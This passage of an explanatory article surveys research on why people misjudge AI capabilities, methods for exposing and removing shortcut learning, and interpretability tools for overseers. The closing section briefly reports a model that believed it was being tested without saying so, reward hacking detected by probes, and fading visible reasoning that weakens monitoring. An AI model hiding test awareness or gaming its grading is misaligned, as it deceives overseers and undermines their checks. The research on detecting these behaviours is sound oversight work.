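| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 (worst of eight) | 0.392 (best of eight) |

According to one study, more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust them too much. For example, after people saw Llama-2 70B correctly track players swapping positions in a soccer puzzle, they expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

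The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-4 trails Alpaca by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be due to chance. The score also adjusts for the number of mistakes each model makes. At 99% it depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca 61%. GPT-4 could still cause less harm in total by making fewer mistakes. The data support the narrower conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's.

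All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would get most of these questions right. Newer experiments mostly script the AI's errors instead of using a current model, so they provide newer evidence about people but don't update the ranking of models. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the problem persists because current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking. It concludes that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are badly wrong. Its evidence includes Claude Code's trouble with a chess endgame, an example that doesn't measure those intuitions.

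### Human difficulty as a guide

When people predict a model's results, they rely heavily on how hard the question would be for a person. In laboratory experiments for *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on mathematics problems that people find harder, but its accuracy was unrelated to human difficulty. Raux explained on the podcast Colloquy that people therefore overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones. Participants predicted other people's performance fairly accurately.

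An overseer can correctly predict a model's average score while misjudging its performance on particular kinds of problems. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a model solves 70% of each, but an overseer expects it to solve 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The overseer correctly predicts 70% overall, but will trust the model too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

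*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar contrast in people's predictions of the choices that an AI and other people would make. Participants projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people, but their average predictions of people were substantially more accurate. Projection seems to work better for people because people resemble one another.

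Human difficulty is sometimes a useful guide to how well models will perform. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as editing a schedule. They rated each question by how often people expected an average person to fail it. Unscrambling "efe", for example, was rated 18 out of 100. With few exceptions, the models did worse as difficulty rose. The questions varied widely in difficulty, from 1-digit to 100-digit sums, which may be why the relationship was clearer than in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments.

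But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to safely stop checking. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a reviewer has time to check only the 200 hardest. The first model gets exactly those 200 wrong, so the reviewer can catch every mistake. The second model's mistakes are spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, so the reviewer will see only 40 of them and miss the other 160.

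Checking every answer would still miss some mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. At those rates, a check of all 1,000 answers would miss 20 to 80 of the 200 mistakes. People did well only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify. They could tell which questions were hard but did not reject more answers to them.

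The way models failed had also changed. Early models often gave no usable answer, so users could tell they had failed. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had given none. Non-answers almost disappeared in GPT-4.

The models tested are also out of date. The newest is from 2023, and the study excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, as today's leading models do. Most participants were not experts. Their difficulty in spotting plausible errors is more likely to have persisted than the models' failures at simple sums.

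### Do surprising errors put people off?

If people judge models by human standards, a failure on an easy task should reduce their trust more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this prediction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

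Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. This made it sensible to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The last column of the table shows what a chance would be worth to someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate.

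| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants relied less on the tool when it made more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstrations. But someone who expected their instructions to work 60% of the time would have bid $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15 as errors increased, a drop of 12 cents, twice the actual one.

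Whether participants had seen failures on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to their bids, which averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones. The margin of error includes anything from no reduction for easy failures to one of about 3 cents, the same reduction as from two additional errors. Failures on easy diagrams did significantly lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after seeing five easy failures than after five hard ones.

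A mean bid also can't show whether participants had learned where the tool failed. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams might reasonably bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

### The calculator argument

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unfamiliar pattern of abilities if they can tell what it is. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can't do anything else, but people rely on them because they know what to expect.

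They distinguish two properties of a tool. Alignment is how well its strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier, because a user who starts with the right expectations needs fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity through long experience, or because the tool's failures follow an obvious pattern. In the diagram experiment, both patterns of failure were fairly obvious, which could explain why people reacted to them similarly.

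The comparison with chatbots has limits, because a calculator's buttons only let users enter sums, which it can handle, while a chatbot accepts any question and usually produces a fluent answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that users cannot see at first in which areas a model is reliable, so its value to them depends on whether they can find those areas as well as on its average quality.

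Clarity, as Anthis and colleagues define it, is also a feeling of certainty, which can be mistaken. The user who gave model B single-variable calculus, for example, had no doubt about what it could do. Calculators are safe to rely on because people's confidence in them is justified.

### Whether experience corrects expectations

People learn from using a model, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated assistant whose accuracy on each task was fixed in advance. People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, requires.

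Suppose a user expects an assistant to be 90% accurate, with as much confidence as if they had already seen nine successes and one failure. The assistant then gets five of ten tasks right. The combined record is 14 successes in 20, so Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of 70%. A user who lowers their estimate by only half as much ends up at 80%, though the real accuracy may be only 50%.

People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Each extra ten points in their final estimate on one task went with three or four extra points in their first estimate on the next. Someone who finished the grammar task expecting 95% accuracy instead of 65% would start travel planning with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational standard. Some carry-over would make sense if the model's abilities rose and fell together, but these users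 could infer nothing about the assistant's travel planning from its success at grammar.

People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more strongly correlated than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to estimate another player's scores on 16 trivia quizzes about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Some were told the player was a person and others that it was an AI. The researchers had matched the person and the AI on accuracy in each topic.

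Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. The rest saw the real scores after each quiz, and their estimates improved over the first four to six quizzes and then changed little. After all 16 quizzes, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Their estimates for individual topics were worse. These were too close to the AI's overall average, so people underestimated its performance on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Each person had seen only four scores per topic, and more might have helped. But *Human Learning about AI* found that people kept wrongly predicting the AI's performance from how hard tasks are for humans, even after seeing many of its results.

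Outside experiments, people often get no feedback. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A superhuman ability could therefore go undiscovered for years, as in Manheim's example of doctors who reject a model's treatment advice.

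Knowing how a system works may not help people catch its mistakes either. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people watched a video about an AI writing assistant before using it to write a cover letter. One version covered only how to use the assistant, while the other also explained how it worked. The assistant's suggestions included planted spelling and grammar mistakes. People who had seen the explanation found the assistant easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions and left more errors in their letters. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The study was small, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result is only suggestive. The study also did not test teaching people where a system fails, which would probably help most.

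### Specialists

Expertise does not reliably protect people from these mistakes. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked on open-source software with and without AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed that the tools had saved them time. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. The experiment is still relevant because specialists doing familiar work misjudged whether the tools had helped or hindered them.

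Other professions have had similar trouble. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Qi and Wang cite evidence that wrong AI output can lead radiologists to abandon correct diagnoses.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents are even harder to oversee because they carry out many steps on their own. The paper describes research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both are reasonable ways to save time, but the second can fail, because OpenAI's review of coding benchmarks found tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Specialists may be especially likely to rely too much on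 AI just outside their own field, for example when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Long experience could make oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Users also get tired of approving an agent's requests and stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position and chose evidence to support it, but their point complicates the hope that people will learn a model's limits by using it, because users may lose the skill they need to check its work as they learn its habits.

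Better models can make the problem worse. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model in which workers with limited time put less effort into each project when they think the AI is more capable. If they overestimate it, a more powerful AI can lower the total output of worker and machine over some range. If they underestimate it, improvements still help, but more slowly. Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers and a careful reviewer catches 180, leaving 20. If its successor makes only 100 mistakes but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 50, the number left rises to 50.

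### Unfamiliar or unpredictable?

On balance, these studies suggest that unpredictable ability is a greater problem than unfamiliar ability. Model B has a strange gap in its knowledge, but a user who knew about the gap would give it only arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions. B would then get all 200 questions right and be better than A in every respect.

The two problems are hard to separate in practice because unfamiliarity causes much of the unpredictability. People initially expect a model to have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and they revise that expectation slowly. Anthis and colleagues propose separating the two with an experiment that compares errors on easy tasks with errors that are random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect people to rely less on a tool with obscure errors than on one that fails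 at easy tasks. Until someone runs this experiment, the calculator argument remains a plausible explanation for a result that was not statistically significant.

Predictability is also a limited safeguard, because people can learn only about abilities they see in use. An editor who uses a model to correct grammar may learn to predict its corrections very well without knowing that the model can also identify the author of an unsigned manuscript.

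It is uncertain how well short online experiments represent professional oversight. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, half the participants finished within 12 minutes, and no participant could question the model they were judging. A professional can test a model for months, keep records and ask colleagues, and has much more to lose from a mistake. These differences should make professionals better at predicting a model's behavior.

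Other differences made the task easier for the online participants. They usually judged short answers to questions with a known solution, and some learned immediately whether the AI had been right. A professional may have to review thousands of lines of code or a diagnosis that nobody will check for years. Professionals probably also update too slowly, since psychologists have documented this tendency for decades in judgments unrelated to AI. But a hospital cannot estimate how many wrong answers its radiologists would accept from the finding that volunteers accepted 10% to 40% of them. It could find out by mixing cases with known AI errors into the radiologists' ordinary work and counting how many errors they miss.

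## Changing tests and training to expose or remove shortcuts

A hospital can measure how well its radiologists catch AI errors by counting the ones they miss, but this doesn't stop the model from making errors. Test designers can try to write tests whose scores reveal shortcuts before anyone relies on the model, and developers can try to remove the shortcuts through training.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

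In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones after adding a watermark to every photograph. In 98% of the training photographs, the watermark was bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. The classifier scored 94% on held-back photographs with the same pattern, but 51% on photographs in which every combination of expression and watermark was equally common.

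A counterfactual pair can show the problem using only one face. An editor starts with a photograph and changes one thing at a time.

| Photograph | Correct answer | Solver that goes by the mouth | Solver that goes by the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: no smile, faint watermark | Not smiling | Not smiling | Not smiling |
| Smile added, watermark still faint | Smiling | Smiling | Not smiling |
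| Watermark made bold, still no smile | Not smiling | Not smiling | Smiling |

People have to suspect the watermark before they would test it by making it bold. To add a smile, they only need to know what a smile is, because the edit leaves everything else in the photograph the same, including cues that nobody has noticed.

To build a contrast set, people who know the subject make small edits to a test's existing questions that change the right answer. A solver gets credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. When there are two possible answers, a solver that relies entirely on a cue the edits did not change will give the same answer to both versions and get exactly one right. It would score 50% by question but 0% by pair, whereas random guessing would get 25% of the pairs.

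This works well for sentences, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's edited contexts, but X-rays are much harder to edit. Nobody can remove pneumonia from an image of lungs and be sure that nothing else has changed, and swapping in another patient's X-ray changes almost everything. Even the smile test could fail, because editing software might add the invisible patterns that occur in real photographs of smiles, and a classifier that relied on those patterns would pass.

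### Private and generated questions

Keeping questions private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't remove cues to those answers. If SNLI's crowd workers had written another 1,000 hypotheses and a laboratory had kept them private, negations would still have been a cue for "definitely false". Privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

Generating questions with a program lets researchers control how often a cue appears. If the program never produced the cue, the imaginary cue-reading model's score would fall from 75 to 15. A program can also make many versions of one problem, as Mondorf and colleagues' did, so a rule that works by coincidence will probably fail on some of them.

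A test's author can control only the features they have thought of, and generated questions have regularities of their own. Having a language model write the questions does not avoid this, since classifiers have learned to answer machine-written inference questions without seeing the premise.

### Tests drawn from other sources

An easier and very common check is to test a model on an existing dataset from a different source. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well this reveals shortcuts in models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. They took ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset, five of them popular downloads and five their own, and ranked them in two ways.

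One ranking used the models' scores on each of five other datasets. The other used five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words that also appear in the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided held-back SQuAD questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and measured how much a model's accuracy dropped on the second group. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

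They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts. The paper gives two slightly different values of τ for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average accuracy lost without shortcuts, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
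| SQuAD (held-back questions) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models form 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.70 means that the two rankings put about 85% of those pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.09 means about 55%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Two of the five outside datasets were therefore much worse at revealing shortcuts than ordinary held-back questions. Even a fairly high τ did not guarantee that the top-ranked model relied least on shortcuts. A T5 model came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy without shortcuts, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

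The last column helps explain why outside tests can fail to expose shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD, so those shortcuts must also work in the other datasets. A model can therefore score well on a second dataset by using the same shortcut, and that score will look like evidence that it uses none.

The high values of τ may also overstate the quality of the better datasets. The weakest model, BERT-Base, came last on four of the six datasets and relied on shortcuts most, so some of the agreement probably reflects weak models being worse at everything. All ten models are small by current standards, and Štefánik and colleagues could test only for shortcuts already documented.

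### Profiles of component abilities

Another approach is to replace the single score with a profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands of the solver, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. GPT-4o used written descriptions of the levels to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The rated questions form a test battery called ADeLe.

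To measure an ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate against the level of demand for that ability, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which a fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower its average score but should leave its measured ability about the same.

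A profile like this could distinguish the person from the cue-reading model, even though both scored 75 out of 100. Suppose the test has 20 questions at each of five levels of demand, and 16 of the 20 at each level contain the cue.

| Level of demand | Person, correct out of 20 | Model, correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
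| Total | 75 | 75 |

The person does worse as the questions get harder, but the model does equally well at every level because the cue is always just as easy to read. Such steady performance is a strong sign that the model is not using the ability the questions were meant to test, and an evaluator could notice it without knowing what the cue is.

However, the summary figure would be misleading because it would rank the model ahead of the person. The person's success rate crosses 50% at about level 4.5, while the model's is still 75% at level 5, so the fitted curve would put the model's ability above 5. An evaluator has to look at the shape of the curve as well as the summary figure.

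The scales describe what a question demands of someone who solves it in the intended way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a follow-up that extends the approach to models' tendencies, defines demands as what "a fully competent solver must satisfy". A solver that uses a different method may not need to satisfy them. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this with a scale for how unusual a question is, which helps identify likely memorization. They also include a separate rating of how easily someone could guess the answer from obvious cues, but GPT-4o can rate only the cues it recognizes.

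Mitts (2025), in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, chose which skills to measure by asking people how they answer questions about videos, in 8 interviews and a survey of 1,515 people. Overseers might find such criteria easy to interpret, but people are unlikely to list an ability they don't have. Mitts did not score any models on the criteria.

A simple classifier using only ADeLe's ratings also predicted which questions a model would get right, with an average AUC of 0.84 across 15 models. The AUC fell to 0.81 for new kinds of task and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, published after the work appeared in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar benchmarks, and AUC is a different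 measure from accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Exposing a shortcut doesn't remove it, and neither does making the model bigger. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on language models, found that larger models were often more prone to shortcuts, including those they pick up from examples in a prompt. The models it covered are now old, but the finding is a reason to change the training.

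Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a method Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, divides the training data into groups by correct answer and cue. In their best-known test, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. The four groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water.

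Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the lowest average penalty, or loss ℓ, over all the photographs. Group DRO first averages the loss within each group *g*, which contains *n*(*g*) photographs:

*L*(*f*, *g*) = (1/*n*(*g*)) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), summed over the photographs in *g*

It then looks for the model whose worst group does best:

min over *f* of [ max over *g* of *L*(*f*, *g*) ]

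Suppose that the background matches the bird in 980 of 1,000 photographs. Of the other 20, ten show a waterbird on land and ten show a landbird on water. Let the loss be the error rate.

| Rule | Average error | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 2% | 100% |
| Go by the bird, with 5% errors in every group | 5% | 5% |

Ordinary training selects the background rule because 2% is less than 5%, while group DRO selects the bird rule. In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with higher losses so far.

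Group DRO can fail if a large network memorizes the 20 exceptions. Training loss is then almost zero for every group, but the network can still rely on the background in new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalized large weights. According to Delzer and Bender, group DRO significantly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and natural language inference.

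Its main practical drawback is that someone must label the group of every training example. For Waterbirds, that means knowing that the background matters and recording it for each photograph.

### Retraining only the last layer

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that needs group labels for far fewer examples. It assumes that an ordinarily trained network has already learned to recognize both the bird and the background, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. Developers freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

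Later work had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even if the new data is as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including Waterbirds, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They separately varied the balance of the initial training data and the retraining data, with the smaller groups ranging from 5% of the size of the larger ones to the same size. Retraining substantially improved accuracy in the worst group only when the new data was better balanced than the old, so the method still depends on someone knowing which groups to balance.

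Retraining the last layer also leaves the model's ability to detect the cue intact, because the layers that detect it stay frozen. The model stops using the background to identify birds, but a different last layer could still use that information. Retraining the last layer therefore should not reassure an overseer who is worried about the ability itself and not only its effect on one task.

Delzer and Bender compared both methods on datasets that mostly had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups. The table shows each method's accuracy on new images from the group it classified least accurately. The last column is for counterfactual knowledge distillation, which trains on altered images.

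| Task (misleading cue) | Before | Last layer | Group DRO | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's color cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

This comparison is unfair to the two established methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing left to learn. Last-layer retraining did best on the follicle dataset, which provided 93 retraining images per group instead of eight. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although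 developers normally use it from the start of training.

The comparison shows that these methods can't be trusted much when exceptions are rare. The researchers chose settings using validation data with only two images in each of the smallest groups, so accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Fixes also may not work in new places, as Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

### Finding cues that nobody has named

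Both methods need someone to name the cue first. Records can sometimes supply the groups even if nobody can see the cue. For example, researchers can group slides by the hospital named in the file, even if no pathologist notices the color cast of that hospital's slides. But records don't help with a cue that nobody has thought of, and people are especially likely to overlook a cue they can't perceive.

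One solution is to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. A model that relies on the background will be confident about waterbirds on water and wrong about waterbirds on land. Automatic feature reweighting weights each example in proportion to exp(−γ*p*), where *p* is the first model's probability for the correct answer and γ sets how strongly the method favors difficult examples. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. Hill and colleagues conclude that this works by making the groups more balanced without labelling them. However, blurred or mislabelled photographs also get extra weight, and if the cue always matches the right answer in the data, there are no exceptions to upweight.

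Group labels can also influence which version of a model is selected, even when they aren't used in training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used them to select the best version of each method it compared, including methods that train without them. Someone who didn't know the groups could not have made those choices and might get worse results.

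Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is a way to find the cue directly. It produces a heat map for each image and groups images with similar maps. A person then inspects the groups and decides whether each reflects a sensible method. Earlier researchers had used heat maps to discover that a classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag.

Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for only five of their nine datasets, and consistently accurate ones only for the simple squares. In the smiling dataset, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only 20% of them belonged there. It could not find gender as a cue for hair color. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have drawn them.

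A fix that relies on bad labels can make a model less accurate. On a second version of the cancer dataset, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from a baseline of 42.1% to 75.6% when it used true labels, but lowered it from the same baseline to 38.6% when it used SpRAy's labels.

Two of SpRAy's failures to find the planned shortcuts look better if the aim is to discover unknown ones. It grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and the hair-color photographs by their background. The researchers had not planned either cue, but both may have been real shortcuts. The black bar, for example, appeared only in images of healthy tissue. However, SpRAy relies on a person to interpret the groups, which would be difficult with a cue that is spread across the whole image, like race in X-rays.

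Counterfactual knowledge distillation requires less of the person. Software alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the correct answer has also changed. If the software has only made the watermark bolder, the judge labels the face as still not smiling, and the altered image goes into the training data with that label. The judge doesn't have to identify the watermark. The software can also create exceptions to the shortcut when the original data has none.

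This method had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, but Bender helped develop it. The judge in these experiments was a second model trained on balanced data, which is much easier to arrange in an experiment than in a hospital. On the second cancer dataset, the method lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The software is also designed to produce changes that people can see, so it may miss cues that are invisible to them.

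### When the cue is real evidence

Removing a cue is a mistake if the cue will still be informative where people use the model. The follicle dataset is a borderline case. Biologists define maturity by layers of cells, not by size, but calling every large follicle "growing" and every small one "primordial" would be right for 82% of the images. When the layers are hard to see, size is reasonable evidence if size and maturity are related in the same way in new samples.

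Suppose a model is right 85% of the time without a cue. With the cue, it is right 95% of the time when the cue points to the correct answer and 40% of the time when it misleads. If the cue misleads in a share *q* of cases, the model's accuracy with the cue is 95 − 55*q* percent, so using the cue improves average accuracy if *q* is below about 18%. But average accuracy is the wrong standard if most of the misleading cases come from one group of patients. This is a good reason to use group DRO even when it lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

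Removing a shortcut cue can also remove useful information. Some methods subtract the direction in a model's internal state that represents the cue. Delzer and Bender point out that if this direction overlaps with the one for the real feature, the subtraction removes part of both. The removed information may also be useful in itself, like the signs of heart failure in Kim and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

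The risk of training a model to ignore a real signal is greatest when people judge which features are legitimate. Manheim gives the example of a model that finds cancers no radiologist can see. If software added the faint sign of such a cancer to a healthy scan, the model would change its answer to "cancer", but a radiologist who saw no difference would label the altered scan "healthy". Training on that label would teach the model to ignore a real sign of disease. Developers could avoid this by checking the sign against biopsies or later scans of real patients before training the model to ignore it.

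## Inspecting models and assisting overseers

Developers can leave a model's ability in place and help the overseer see or check how the model uses it, instead of training the model to ignore a cue. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The second condition is the difficult one when a model has an ability the overseer lacks. Many experiments on assisting overseers have tested people who lacked only time or information, which is an easier problem.

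### Reading and removing features

A single number in a network's internal state often responds to several unrelated things, so people can rarely say what it represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are usually easier to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) used them to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong rule.

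The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. Group DRO cannot help with such data because there are no exceptions to give more weight. Marks and colleagues instead edited the classifier:

1. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers and kept the 67 that mattered most.
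2. They read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether it was relevant to profession.
3. They switched off the 55 features that they judged irrelevant, such as one that promoted words associated with women.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the original data.

The result was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

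| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues had used no labelled exceptions. Readable features were essential to this result. When they removed 55 neurons instead, accuracy reached only 75.5%, even though they had used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

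In principle, the method can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but this experiment did not test that, because the researchers had chosen the biographies for their gender cue. The language model was also tiny, and the method cannot reveal anything the autoencoder fails to capture. The method should work for an overseer who missed a cue but would understand it once they saw it. A feature that responds to fine texture across a whole X-ray would be much harder for an overseer to judge.

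### Translating internal states into words

Two leading laboratories have since given less priority to explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

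*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting a model's internal states into words, using two copies of the model. One copy describes an internal state, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

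Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one response, probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model exploits the grading instead of doing the task. Anthropic already uses interpretability-based monitors in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

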